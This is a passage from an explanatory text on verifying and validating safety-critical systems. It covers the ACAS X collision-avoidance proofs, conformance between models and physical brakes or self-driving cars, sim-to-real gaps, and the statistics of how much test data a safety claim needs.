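In one of the remaining cases, a slow approach, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart and closing at 90 feet per second. The ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 300 feet above it, is descending at 3,000. The table's advice is to keep descending. If the pilot obeys after five seconds and can respond to a second advisory only after seven, the second advisory comes too late. The strongest descent that ACAS X can request is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder keeps catching up, and a climb no longer helps either. An initial advisory to climb would have worked.

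The number of counterexamples has to be read together with the number of unresolvable points, where no advice would help. When the assumed pilot takes one second to respond instead of none, the counterexamples in the calmest setting fall from 266 million to 100 million, but the unresolvable points rise by about 240 million. Unresolvable points can't count against the table, so the fall in counterexamples doesn't mean that slower pilots are safer.

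### An intruder that manoeuvres

The good advice in the worked encounter can become unsafe if the intruder does not fly straight. Suppose the ownship follows that advice and climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, but the intruder's pilot notices the danger and slows the descent at g/4, levelling off 561 feet above the ownship's starting height. The ownship comes within 100 feet of that height after 18.4 seconds, when the aircraft are about 310 feet apart horizontally, resulting in a near mid-air collision.

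*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models the encounter as a game in dGL, with the intruder as the opponent. Real pilots don't want to collide, but a confused pilot can do as much harm as a hostile one. In one set of models, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a limit c. In another model, it can vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum but cannot turn around and chase the ownship.

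If the intruder manoeuvres vertically, the ownship's winning strategy is to accelerate at g/4 + c, where c is the intruder's maximum vertical acceleration. This keeps the ownship's acceleration relative to the intruder at g/4 or more. If the intruder can accelerate at g/4, for example, the ownship must be able to accelerate at g/2. As Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge, no proof could guarantee the ownship's safety against an intruder that is more agile in every respect.

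Their theorem covers more behaviour by the intruder, but it guarantees only that some choice of acceleration is safe, and the ownship's pilot has to make it, whereas under the earlier theorem every way of complying with the advisory is safe. Cleaveland and colleagues also express the target speed relative to the intruder. In the worked encounter, the aircraft should separate vertically at 50 feet per second, so once the intruder has levelled off, the ownship must climb at 3,000 feet per minute, twice the figure in the advisory. The games leave out the pilot's reaction delay, turns by the ownship and sensor errors. The model with a varying closing speed doesn't allow for later corrections to the advice.

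The proofs got much longer as the models became more realistic. The simplest took 163 steps in KeYmaera X and 18 seconds to check. The longest, which covered advice that can still be corrected, took 3,402 steps and half an hour to check. Cleaveland and colleagues caution that these figures depend partly on how the proof is written.

### Transferring a proof between two models

Each safe region has an implicit and an explicit form. The implicit form is the condition that the aircraft stay apart at every future moment. It is easier to use in a proof, but a computer can't check it quickly because it refers to infinitely many moments. The comparison with the table therefore requires the explicit form, which is a list of inequalities like the ones with 730 and 775 feet.

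Jeannin and colleagues proved the safety theorem for the implicit form, then proved that the implicit and explicit forms are equivalent under certain conditions, for example that the closing speed isn't negative. The standard rule for replacing one formula with another works only if the two are always equivalent, so it couldn't be used to transfer the safety proof to the explicit model. A person had to do that by hand, which took more than 200 proof commands.

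Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, cut this to 16. They use an extension of dL that can express that one system refines another, meaning that the second can reach every state the first can. If the second system is safe, so is the first. Their method leaves the user to prove only that the conditions hold where the models differ. This is easy here because the conditions concern constants and the direction of the advisory.

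This saving came from better logic and ordinary automation, without a language model. It matters for later work because engineers revise a model many times and shouldn't have to redo the whole proof after each change.

### Radar data, pilots and flight tests

The proofs can't show how many collisions ACAS X will prevent, because safe regions don't describe how often aircraft get into a given encounter. Estimating that number requires data on real traffic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory used radar data to build statistical models of how aircraft move when they meet. Engineers can simulate large numbers of random encounters from such a model and count the near mid-air collisions with and without ACAS X. Other simulations that Jeannin and colleagues cite replay tracks from recorded flights. Simulations can include turns, sensor noise and the complete system, but they cover only finitely many encounters.

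Cleaveland and colleagues also describe a more targeted search for encounters that TCAS resolves and ACAS X doesn't. This search is useful to a regulator because a new system can prevent more collisions overall and still cause some that the old one would have avoided.

The figures for the pilot's response must also come from outside the proof. The theorem holds for any delay, but someone must decide whether five seconds is realistic. In the 2016 comparison, the number of unresolvable points rose from 10.4 billion with immediate, steady responses to 13.5 billion with five-second delays and accelerations of up to g/2. If new evidence shows that pilots respond more slowly, the team can rerun the comparison without changing the proof.

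Pilots may also not follow an advisory at all. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of its TCAS advisory to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS had advised. All the theorems about ACAS X assume that the pilot eventually follows the advisory, so they don't cover such a case.

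Flight tests and an industry standard also preceded approval of ACAS X. A flight test includes the actual sensors, display and crew, whereas the hybrid models replace them with exact positions and a few numbers.

### What today's AI could have shortened

The proofs would probably take much less time now. According to Jeannin and colleagues, most of the proof effort went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables. Cleaveland and colleagues describe similar work, in which they split the problem into cases, abbreviated long terms and picked out the relevant assumptions.

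GPT-5 found proofs for all five systems that Kabra and colleagues tested, but its predator–prey proof had only 49 lines, far fewer than the longest ACAS X proof. An obvious experiment would be to have a current model redo the ACAS X proofs. A success would be hard to interpret, though, because the original proofs have been online for years and the model may have learned from them.

Coding agents could also write the comparison program and sort the counterexamples into types. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues wanted better sorting because developers can't read millions of cases. Only more machines or a better algorithm would shorten the eight days of computing.

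The largest saving might come from trying more models. The group learned that its first safety requirement was too strict only after presenting results to the designers. It listed vertical acceleration by the intruder as future work in 2016, and the paper with the game models appeared in 2021, though publication dates are a poor measure of working time. Proofs that took less work would let a team show designers several versions of a model early on and drop those that raise too many false alarms.

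AI would have helped much less with the evidence about traffic and pilots. It can quickly set up a comparison between pilots who respond in five seconds and pilots who respond in seven, but someone still has to measure how long real pilots take.

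## Testing a model against the physical system

After fitting a model and proving a theorem about it, a team still has to check whether the real machine behaves as the model predicts. The basic method is to hold out some data. The team writes down the model's prediction for conditions it didn't use for fitting, then runs the machine in those conditions and compares the measurement with the prediction. Suppose the braking-car team fitted b = 4 to stops from 20 m/s. For a stop from 15 m/s, the model predicts 225/8 = 28.1 metres, but the car takes 30 metres.

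Once a model has been adjusted to fit its test data, those data are part of the fit, and only fresh data can test the model. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) criticized some groundwater modellers for calling a model verified after such an adjustment. These modellers fit the model to half of their data and test it on the other half, and the test nearly always goes badly enough that they adjust the model again.

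### Three sources of error

The missing 1.9 metres could come from the computation, from the value of b, or from the equation itself.

A simulation moves forward in small time steps, and a simple one might treat the speed as constant within each step. For a car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s², the exact stopping distance is 40 metres, but this simulation gives 45 metres with steps of half a second and 41 with steps of a tenth. The team can find such numerical errors without a car, by shortening the steps to see whether the answer changes or by comparing the answer with an exact formula. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that such checks can give a high degree of confidence, and that testing the equations against reality is the major bottleneck.

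If only the braking deceleration b is wrong, changing its value will correct the predictions at every speed, but no value will do so if the equation has the wrong form. For a car whose brakes take half a second to engage, b = v²/(2d), where v is the initial speed and d is the stopping distance, gives 3.3 m/s² for stops from 10 m/s, 4.0 m/s² from 20 m/s and 4.3 m/s² from 30 m/s. A steady rise like this suggests that something is missing from the equation.

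Errors can also cancel. A car with b = 4.44 stops from 20 m/s in 45 metres. The simulation with half-second steps also predicts 45 metres if someone has mistakenly entered b = 5. From 30 m/s, however, the simulation predicts 97.5 metres and the car needs 101. Oreskes and colleagues warn that modellers often have no way to know that errors have cancelled. Modellers can detect numerical errors, though, which is a good reason to remove them first.

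### From one brake to the whole car

If a complete car stops two metres late, the fault could be in the tyres, the brake pads, the hydraulics or the software. Engineers therefore test single parts first, then assembled subsystems, then the complete car. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a fault found only at the end can cost orders of magnitude more to correct, because the team may have to revise the software, the design and the requirements.

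Lützow and colleagues used a test bench for a single car brake. The disc, pads and hydraulic unit are real, while a rotating mass and a motor stand in for the car. The bench measures pressure and braking torque rather than stopping distance, so it gives no information about the grip between tyre and road.

Tests of self-driving cars also go through intermediate stages, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe:

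- Model-in-the-loop: the driving logic and its surroundings are both computational models.
- Software-in-the-loop: the actual driving software runs in a simulated world.
- Hardware-in-the-loop: physical hardware, such as the car's control computer, receives simulated inputs.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop: a physical car reacts to surroundings that are partly or wholly virtual.

These names don't specify exactly which parts are real. For example, a vehicle-in-the-loop test that uses simulated camera images can reveal a weak brake but not a dirty lens.

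### What counts as agreement

The team also has to decide what kind of agreement it needs between model and machine. A conformance relation defines this precisely. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare three relations, from weakest to strongest:

- Reachset conformance: at each moment, whatever the real system does lies within the set of outputs that the model could produce at that moment.
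- Trace conformance: the model can reproduce every whole sequence of outputs that the real system can produce.
- Simulation conformance: the model can also reproduce the internal states that go with each sequence, so the team has to measure those states too.

A pendulum at rest illustrates the difference between reachset conformance and trace conformance. In the model, a disturbance shifts the pendulum by a distance a to the left or right, and it is still there at the next time step. The model therefore allows both positions at each step. If a real pendulum were on the left at the first step and on the right at the second, it would satisfy reachset conformance, because each position is possible at its own step, but it would violate trace conformance, because the model can't produce that sequence.

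The choice of conformance relation determines which proved properties carry over to the real machine. "The car is never beyond the obstacle" concerns one moment at a time, so reachset conformance is enough. "Once the brake pressure has risen, it doesn't fall until the car stops" connects different moments, so it needs trace conformance. A property of something that isn't among the outputs, such as the temperature inside the brake disc, needs simulation conformance. The safety theorems about cars and trains mostly need only reachset conformance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that this relation, the weakest of the three, allows simpler models with smaller uncertainties.

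### Widening the bounds until the data fit

To make a model reachset-conformant, engineers add uncertain terms to its equations and widen the bounds on those terms until the model's reachable sets contain every measurement. The car's six wet stops from 20 m/s took between 47 and 55 metres. To cover them, the team replaces b = 4 with b = 4 + w, where w lies between −α and α. The longest stop corresponds to b = 3.64, so the smallest α that covers all six is 0.36, and the model now predicts stops of 46 to 55 metres. If a seventh stop takes 58 metres, α has to grow to 0.55. A full comparison would also check the car's speed and position at every recorded moment during each stop.

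When a model has several uncertain terms, many combinations of bounds would cover the data. Lützow and colleagues use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the combination that keeps the reachable sets smallest. Sets that are too large make the model useless. For example, a model that allowed b to be anything above zero would cover every stop, but no controller could be proved safe with it.

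The researchers recorded eight hard stops from 100 km/h on their bench. The brake was cold, warm, wet or corroded, and it had a different history of use before each test. They count 96 combinations of these conditions, each of which would conventionally need its own model. Instead, they fitted one model with six uncertain terms to six of the tests. Three of the six bounds on these terms were zero, and the resulting reachable sets also enclosed the two held-out tests.

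This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The held-out tests were dry, and each of their conditions also occurred in a fitted test, while the wet and corroded cases were all used for fitting. All eight tests followed the same pressure command. Lützow and colleagues say a useful guarantee would need many more tests with varied commands. By their formula, with six bounds and six tests, the guaranteed chance of covering a new test is only one in seven.

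They then doubled a setting in the pressure controller and recorded a ninth test. The pressure rose faster than the old model allowed between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start, so they had to widen two of the bounds. For an untested design change, they suggest widening the bounds by a margin based on engineering judgment, which gives no statistical guarantee.

### Why the inclusion remains a hypothesis

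A reachability proof covers a run of the real machine only if that run stays inside the model's reachable sets. Applying the proof to every run therefore means making an assumption about runs that haven't happened yet. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) defines reachset conformance over a particular series of tests, so it can be checked completely. But a safety claim requires the reachable sets to contain the machine's behavior for all permitted starting states and commands. No finite number of runs can prove this, although a single new run outside the sets would refute it.

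Each run also has gaps between readings. The brake bench took a reading every 0.015 seconds, and a car travelling at 100 km/h moves 42 centimetres in that time. A theorem about every moment therefore needs a further argument that nothing dangerous can happen between readings.

Widening a parameter's range can hide an error in the equations. Stops by the car with the half-second delay gave values of b from 3.3 to 4.3. A model that omits the delay but allows any b in this range covers every stop the team tested, from 10, 20 and 30 m/s. At a parking speed of 5 m/s, it predicts a stopping distance of at most 3.75 metres, but the car takes 5 metres because it travels 2.5 metres before the brakes engage.

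The bounds can also help locate missing physics. In *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), the model of a small four-rotor drone left out the ground effect, the change in lift close to the ground. The fitted uncertainty was almost entirely in the vertical velocity, which a missing lift force would affect. An engineer who sees one large bound among several small ones should probably look for missing physics there before accepting the wider model.

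Component tests can also help show that a model of the whole system is conformant. Lützow and colleagues state a theorem that if each component's model is reachset-conformant, so is the model made by connecting them in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. With five components in four versions each, engineers could then analyse 20 component models instead of 1,024 complete systems. However, the combined model can be more conservative. When the researchers connected separate models of the brake's hydraulics and friction, the combined model predicted a wider range of torques than one fitted to the whole brake. The statistical part of the guarantee also assumes that each component is tested under conditions similar to those inside the complete machine.

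### A pedestrian on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares simulated and physical tests of the same self-driving car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian is crossing. The pedestrian stops in the road for a moment, then walks on. Three numbers define each test: when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The centres of the car and the pedestrian must always stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

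A program searched 1,294 versions of the scenario in a simulator with a detailed copy of the test track. About 2% violated the requirement. The researchers chose seven cases to run several times each on the real track, where a motorized platform pulled a dummy in front of the car.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
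| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The simulation was right in 62.5% of the runs it predicted to be unsafe and 93.3% of those it predicted to be safe. The car hit the dummy in one of the unsafe runs. The percentages are rough because there were so few runs, but they are good enough to show that the simulator helped choose tests. If the versions had been picked at random, most of the runs would probably have been safe.

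The simulator would be much less useful as proof of safety. In the one run that it wrongly predicted to be safe, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In one run of a case from the clearly safe group, the distance was 2.79 metres, barely above the limit. Five track runs of a single case gave minimum distances from 3 to 14 metres.

Part of the disagreement came from the test platform, which couldn't start the dummy automatically, so a person triggered it when a timer ran out. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues took the dummy's actual movements from the recordings of four runs and simulated each run five times with them. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones. The researchers measured the difference with the Skorokhod distance, which is the worst deviation between two paths in both space and time. It averaged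 about 5 to 11, in metres or seconds, between the real and simulated paths, and about 1 to 4 between repeated simulations of the same case. If a team could prove a small upper limit on this distance, it could transfer guarantees from the simulator to the road. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough for that.

They also replayed the recordings to find out why the car had failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Even an accurate model of the brakes and tyres would not have predicted these failures.

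### Recent measurements of the gap

A simulator that understates how often a system fails gives engineers false confidence, and one that overstates it sends them after faults that don't exist. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving. About three quarters try to reduce the gap, mostly by making traffic scenes and sensor data more realistic. But a more realistic image doesn't necessarily make the simulated car behave more realistically. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Without measurements from several areas, it is hard to tell whether a more realistic camera image changes the result of a safety test.

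Some recent robot simulators predict real performance well. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) compared simulated and real scores for 22 combinations of robot and task and found an average difference of about 0.04. Fitting the simulator more closely to the real robots narrowed the difference in eight of 14 cases and increased it in one. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.84. On one task, the robot succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up a bowl and a spoon on the first try, but the simulated robot could take several attempts to succeed. The robot did worse in simulation than in reality on tasks that needed precision, where a failed attempt matters more.

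The correlation between simulated and real success rates is useful for ranking robots, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes, but it doesn't establish conformance. If three robots succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of real trials and in 80%, 90% and 100% of simulated ones, the correlation is perfect even though every simulated rate is 20 percentage points too high.

Both of these robot studies trained the robots on real data before testing them in simulation. Results can be far worse when a system is trained in simulation and then tested in the real world. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), an agent trained in simulation failed almost completely on the physical system. This can happen because training rewards any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that relies on a flaw in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites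 simulated robots that learned shortcuts through space that a real robot couldn't pass through. It also cites work suggesting that a less detailed simulator can sometimes prepare a robot better for the real world. A model that predicts ordinary behaviour well may therefore be a poor guide to how a controller optimized inside it will perform on the real machine, so the team has to test the controller there too.

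### Can anyone verify a model of an open system?

Oreskes and colleagues argue that no one can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They had in mind models that governments use to make decisions, such as models used to predict whether radioactive waste would stay put under Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

They use "verify" to mean "establish as true", which they consider possible only in a closed system such as formal logic, where nothing from outside can interfere. A groundwater model is open because it needs the properties of the rock everywhere, but geologists can measure them at only a few places, and drilling enough holes to measure them everywhere would change how the water flows. Even the measurements depend on assumptions about the instruments and the rock.

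A model can match observations and still be wrong. If a model predicts a certain water level and the water is at that level, it is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent, to conclude that the model is right, because a different model might predict the same level. A model that matches past data may also predict the future poorly. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater studies that compared earlier predictions with what later happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately. They conclude that observations can confirm a model only to a degree, and that more numerous and more varied tests provide more support.

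These critics accept that the formal part of a model can be verified, so little of their argument undermines a machine-checked proof. They question the step from the model to the world. Scientists have disagreed about this step for decades. Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists described validation as essential in some papers and impossible in others.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, replies that modellers should ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, not whether it is true. They usually know from the outset that some of their assumptions are false, so it makes little sense to ask whether observations confirm the whole model. In one version of her definition, a model is adequate if certain users, who apply it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose with it. Her example is a storm-surge model that forecasters use to predict whether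 the sea will exceed a dangerous level within 48 hours. Climate scientists make similar judgments. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that they gave some models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but kept them for other quantities.

Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They object that if "adequate" means adequate to show compliance with a regulation, someone still has to ask whether the regulation is adequate. They also ask who decides what level of accuracy is acceptable.

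Parker's view works better for a car than for a waste repository, because a team can repeat a braking test from 20 m/s as often as it likes, whereas nobody can watch a repository for thousands of years and then try again. Stating a purpose makes the hypothesis narrower and easier to test. But "very likely to achieve the purpose" is still a claim about the world, which tests can support but not prove.

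Her definition also includes who uses the model and how, which matters for AI. A braking model may be adequate for a hand-designed controller but inadequate for one that a learning program optimized against it, because the optimization may lead the controller into the situations where the model is wrong. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* takes a similar position on models that AI systems learn from data. It would require whoever deploys a system to establish that such a model is valid for its intended use before anyone trusts the system.

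### What AI can do and what needs a test track

AI can help choose the tests. Fremont and colleagues needed an automatic search to find the few dangerous cases among 1,294, because no simple rule connected the pedestrian's timing with a collision. Their search didn't use a language model, but GPT-5-mini has found counterexamples in simulated cars, so language models may also be able to propose promising cases.

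Coding agents could also do much of the analysis. They could line up recordings from different sensors, rerun each track test in simulation with the actual movements, check whether the errors grow with speed or temperature, and propose terms the model is missing. This might cut the work from weeks to days. The team should keep the held-out measurements where the agent can't read them, because an agent that revises a model until it passes a test on those measurements has fitted the model to them, as the groundwater modellers did.

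The physical runs take as long as before. At the test track, about eight people needed half a day to set up the pedestrian scenario and another half-day for around 25 runs. Each recorded stop on the brake bench required 20 gentler stops first, to bring the disc and pads into a defined condition. For the corroded case, Lützow and colleagues also had to wet the brake and store it for several days.

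## How much test data a safety claim needs

Around 25 runs with the pedestrian dummy took half a day on the test track. If a car passed all 25, the team could claim only that, with 95% confidence, it fails in less than about 12% of such runs. This figure comes from a calculation called the rule of three, which also shows why testing alone can't establish that an aircraft's controls are safe enough.

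### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a trial ends in failure, the same for every trial and independent of the others. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

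A common requirement for passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, don't consider the requirement excessive. Even a system that met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

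They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believed before the test. An observer who knew nothing beforehand and has seen t hours without a failure should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at only 50%. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially have believed in the million from the start, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

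### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

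Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program's failure data and estimated that its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, the last of which would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Each repair can also introduce a new bug, so the failure-free hours before a repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program.

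Cars have a less demanding target because human drivers crash fairly often. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least this safe. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night.

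In a mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year estimate silly because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. He is right that the fleet could be larger, but people would already be riding in those cars, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before that point.

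The robotaxi company Waymo has since driven nearly the smaller distance, 275 million miles. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, its cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. But the 275 million miles must include no deaths. A news report titled *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him or her. This death counts because the human death rate includes every death, whoever was at fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

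Less severe crashes are frequent enough to measure. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Because chance can change such a small count substantially, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, assuming the human figure is right. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes alone.

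All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once used to them. The cars change as well. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

### Model errors over many steps

A safety proof does not fully avoid the problem. It covers every run that the model allows, but the real system can depart from the model, and the chance of this grows with the length of the run. If the chance of a departure is at most ε at each step, multiplying the chances of avoiding one over n steps gives at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a lower bound on the chance that a proved property holds in reality.

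With ε = 0.0001, the bound falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps. A controller running at ten steps a second completes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The limit ε applies at every step, whatever happened at the earlier ones. Suppose instead that every run of 10,000 steps contains exactly one error, at a random step. Each step taken alone has an error probability of 0.0001, but the chance of an error-free run is zero.
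- The number of steps is fixed. As n grows without limit, the guarantee falls to zero.
- The proof is correct, and ε holds in the conditions where the system will operate, including those into which its controller steers it.

The formula is pessimistic when errors are harmless and when they cluster. For example, if worn brakes make the model wrong all day on one day in 10,000, 99.99% of days are free of errors.

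No better formula exists without further information. If a real system has a constant chance ε of failing at each step, and the model leaves this out, the system's chance of surviving n steps is exactly (1 − ε)ⁿ. In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017), Bian and Abate studied a more general case, in which two random models behave almost alike at each step, and proved an upper limit on how much the models' probabilities can differ over a finite run. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) confirms that the limit is tight, meaning that some pairs of models reach it.

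A team still has to establish ε, and doing so by counting error-free steps takes a lot of data. To show that the chance of failure per run is at most 1%, the team needs ε to be about 0.01/n. By the rule of three, that takes 300n steps without a model error, or 300 complete runs. But 300 runs of the whole system without a failure would establish the same 1% bound with no model or proof.

The proof still has advantages. Tests of the brakes remain valid when the software changes, provided the new software uses the brakes under the same conditions. Model errors also usually happen more often than accidents, so the team can find a bad model before anyone is hurt. For very rare failures, though, ε has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

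### How structure reduces the burden

Physical laws let a few tests cover many conditions. If a team tested a braking system as a black box at ten speeds, ten loads and ten slopes, it would have 1,000 combinations to cover. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take 300,000 stops without a failure. With an equation for braking, the team needs to measure only a few constants and check the equation at some of the combinations.

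Conservative bounds remove the need to estimate some probabilities. If the proof allows for the car in front braking as hard as any tyres can, the team doesn't have to know how often drivers brake hard, only that no car can brake harder than the proof assumes.

Engineering margins can greatly reduce the calculated risk without further testing. The braking car's six wet stops had a mean deceleration of 4.0 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.23. If these figures are exact and deceleration in wet stops follows a bell curve, about one in 530 stops from 20 m/s takes more than 60 metres, and one in a billion takes more than 76. Braking 16 metres earlier would therefore make a collision over a million times less likely.

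This result depends mostly on assuming a bell curve. Without assuming a particular curve, the team would need 299 wet stops just to claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of stops brake harder than the weakest one measured. Margins also require a known stress, such as load or speed, that brings the system gradually closer to failure. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has neither such a curve nor such a stress. A program can work for a million inputs and fail on the next because of one unusual combination.

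Testing components separately reduces the amount of testing needed if they fail independently. Suppose a car has two such brake circuits, either of which can stop it, and each fails in at most one hour in 10,000. The probability that both fail in the same hour is then at most one in 100 million. Testing the pair directly would take 300 million hours, while testing each circuit takes 30,000 hours, which ten cars could finish in about four months.

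Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that failures are independent for hardware in separate housings with separate power supplies, but not for software. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Versions written by one language model could well fail together even more often. A long test may not reveal the problem. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in ten billion hours, but suppose the true figure is once in ten million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

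*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a different design, whose chance of failure can be calculated with simple arithmetic and without assuming that two programs fail independently. For example, a reactor might have a complex shutdown system that fails in at most one emergency in 10,000, backed up by a system simple enough to prove correct. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the simple system contains any fault, the chance that both fail in an emergency is at most about one in ten million. It is reasonable to multiply the two probabilities because whether the simple system is faultless doesn't depend on which emergency occurs. But the one in 1,000 is a judgment about the proof and its assumptions, and an assessor has to defend it.

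### Simulating rare failures

A simulator can run far more cases than a test track, but ordinary random simulation is slow for very rare failures. If the car starts braking 76 metres from the obstacle, the simulator would need about 150 billion random wet stops to estimate the one-in-a-billion risk to within roughly 8%.

Importance sampling makes the same estimate with about a thousand simulated stops. The simulator draws decelerations from a bell curve centered on 2.62, the value at which the car just reaches the obstacle, instead of the original curve centered on 4.0. About half of the simulated stops then end in a collision. To correct for this, the program gives each collision a weight equal to the probability density of its deceleration under the original curve divided by the density under the new one. At 2.62, the weight is about 15 in a billion. The average of the weights, with safe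 stops counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the collision risk under the original curve.

Choosing the new distribution is easy with one variable, but hard when a failure takes a long sequence of events. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for such sequences. The program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor noise, wind and the behaviour of other drivers. It earns points for causing a failure and loses them for using unlikely disturbances, so it looks for the most likely way to fail. For the braking car, this might be a slightly wet road combined with a slight camera delay. If the disturbances are independent and each follows a bell curve, two that are each four standard deviations from their averages are together about seven times as likely as a single disturbance six standard deviations away. Engineers used this kind of search to find encounters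 that TCAS resolves and ACAS X doesn't. The search finds probable failures but doesn't estimate the total chance of failing.

Both methods take their probabilities from the simulator, so errors in those probabilities affect the result. The six wet stops are consistent with a true standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.23. In that case, about one stop in 350 takes more than 76 metres, not one in a billion. Simulating more stops would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Likewise, if the simulator omits a brake-line leak that occurs in one stop in a million and always causes a collision, the real risk is a thousand times the estimate. For ACAS X, the probabilities come from encounter models based on radar data, so the results depend on whether traffic still resembles those data.

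### What faster computation changes

Computers can now simulate the three billion hours. If 10,000 processors each run a simulation at 100 times real speed, they need about four months. Butler and Finelli had little hope for accelerated testing of flight controls, partly because someone must also decide whether each output is correct. A program can make that decision using a formal specification, which AI can help write.

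Proofs can remove some of the need for testing. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for software that solves small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problems yet. AI that finds proofs should make this assurance possible for more software. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that proofs don't rule out a mismatch between the model and reality, and that risk remains even with better provers.

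Faster programming can make test evidence go out of date sooner. If an AI system rewrites a car's software every week, a proof checker can recheck the safety theorem for each version, but testers can't drive another 275 million miles before the next one.

More computing also can't reduce the uncertainty about the wet stops. If the team made thirty stops and found the same standard deviation of 0.23, it could be reasonably confident that the true value was no higher than about 0.31. Even then, the chance of needing more than 76 metres to stop could be as high as four in a million.

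## Checking the model while the system runs

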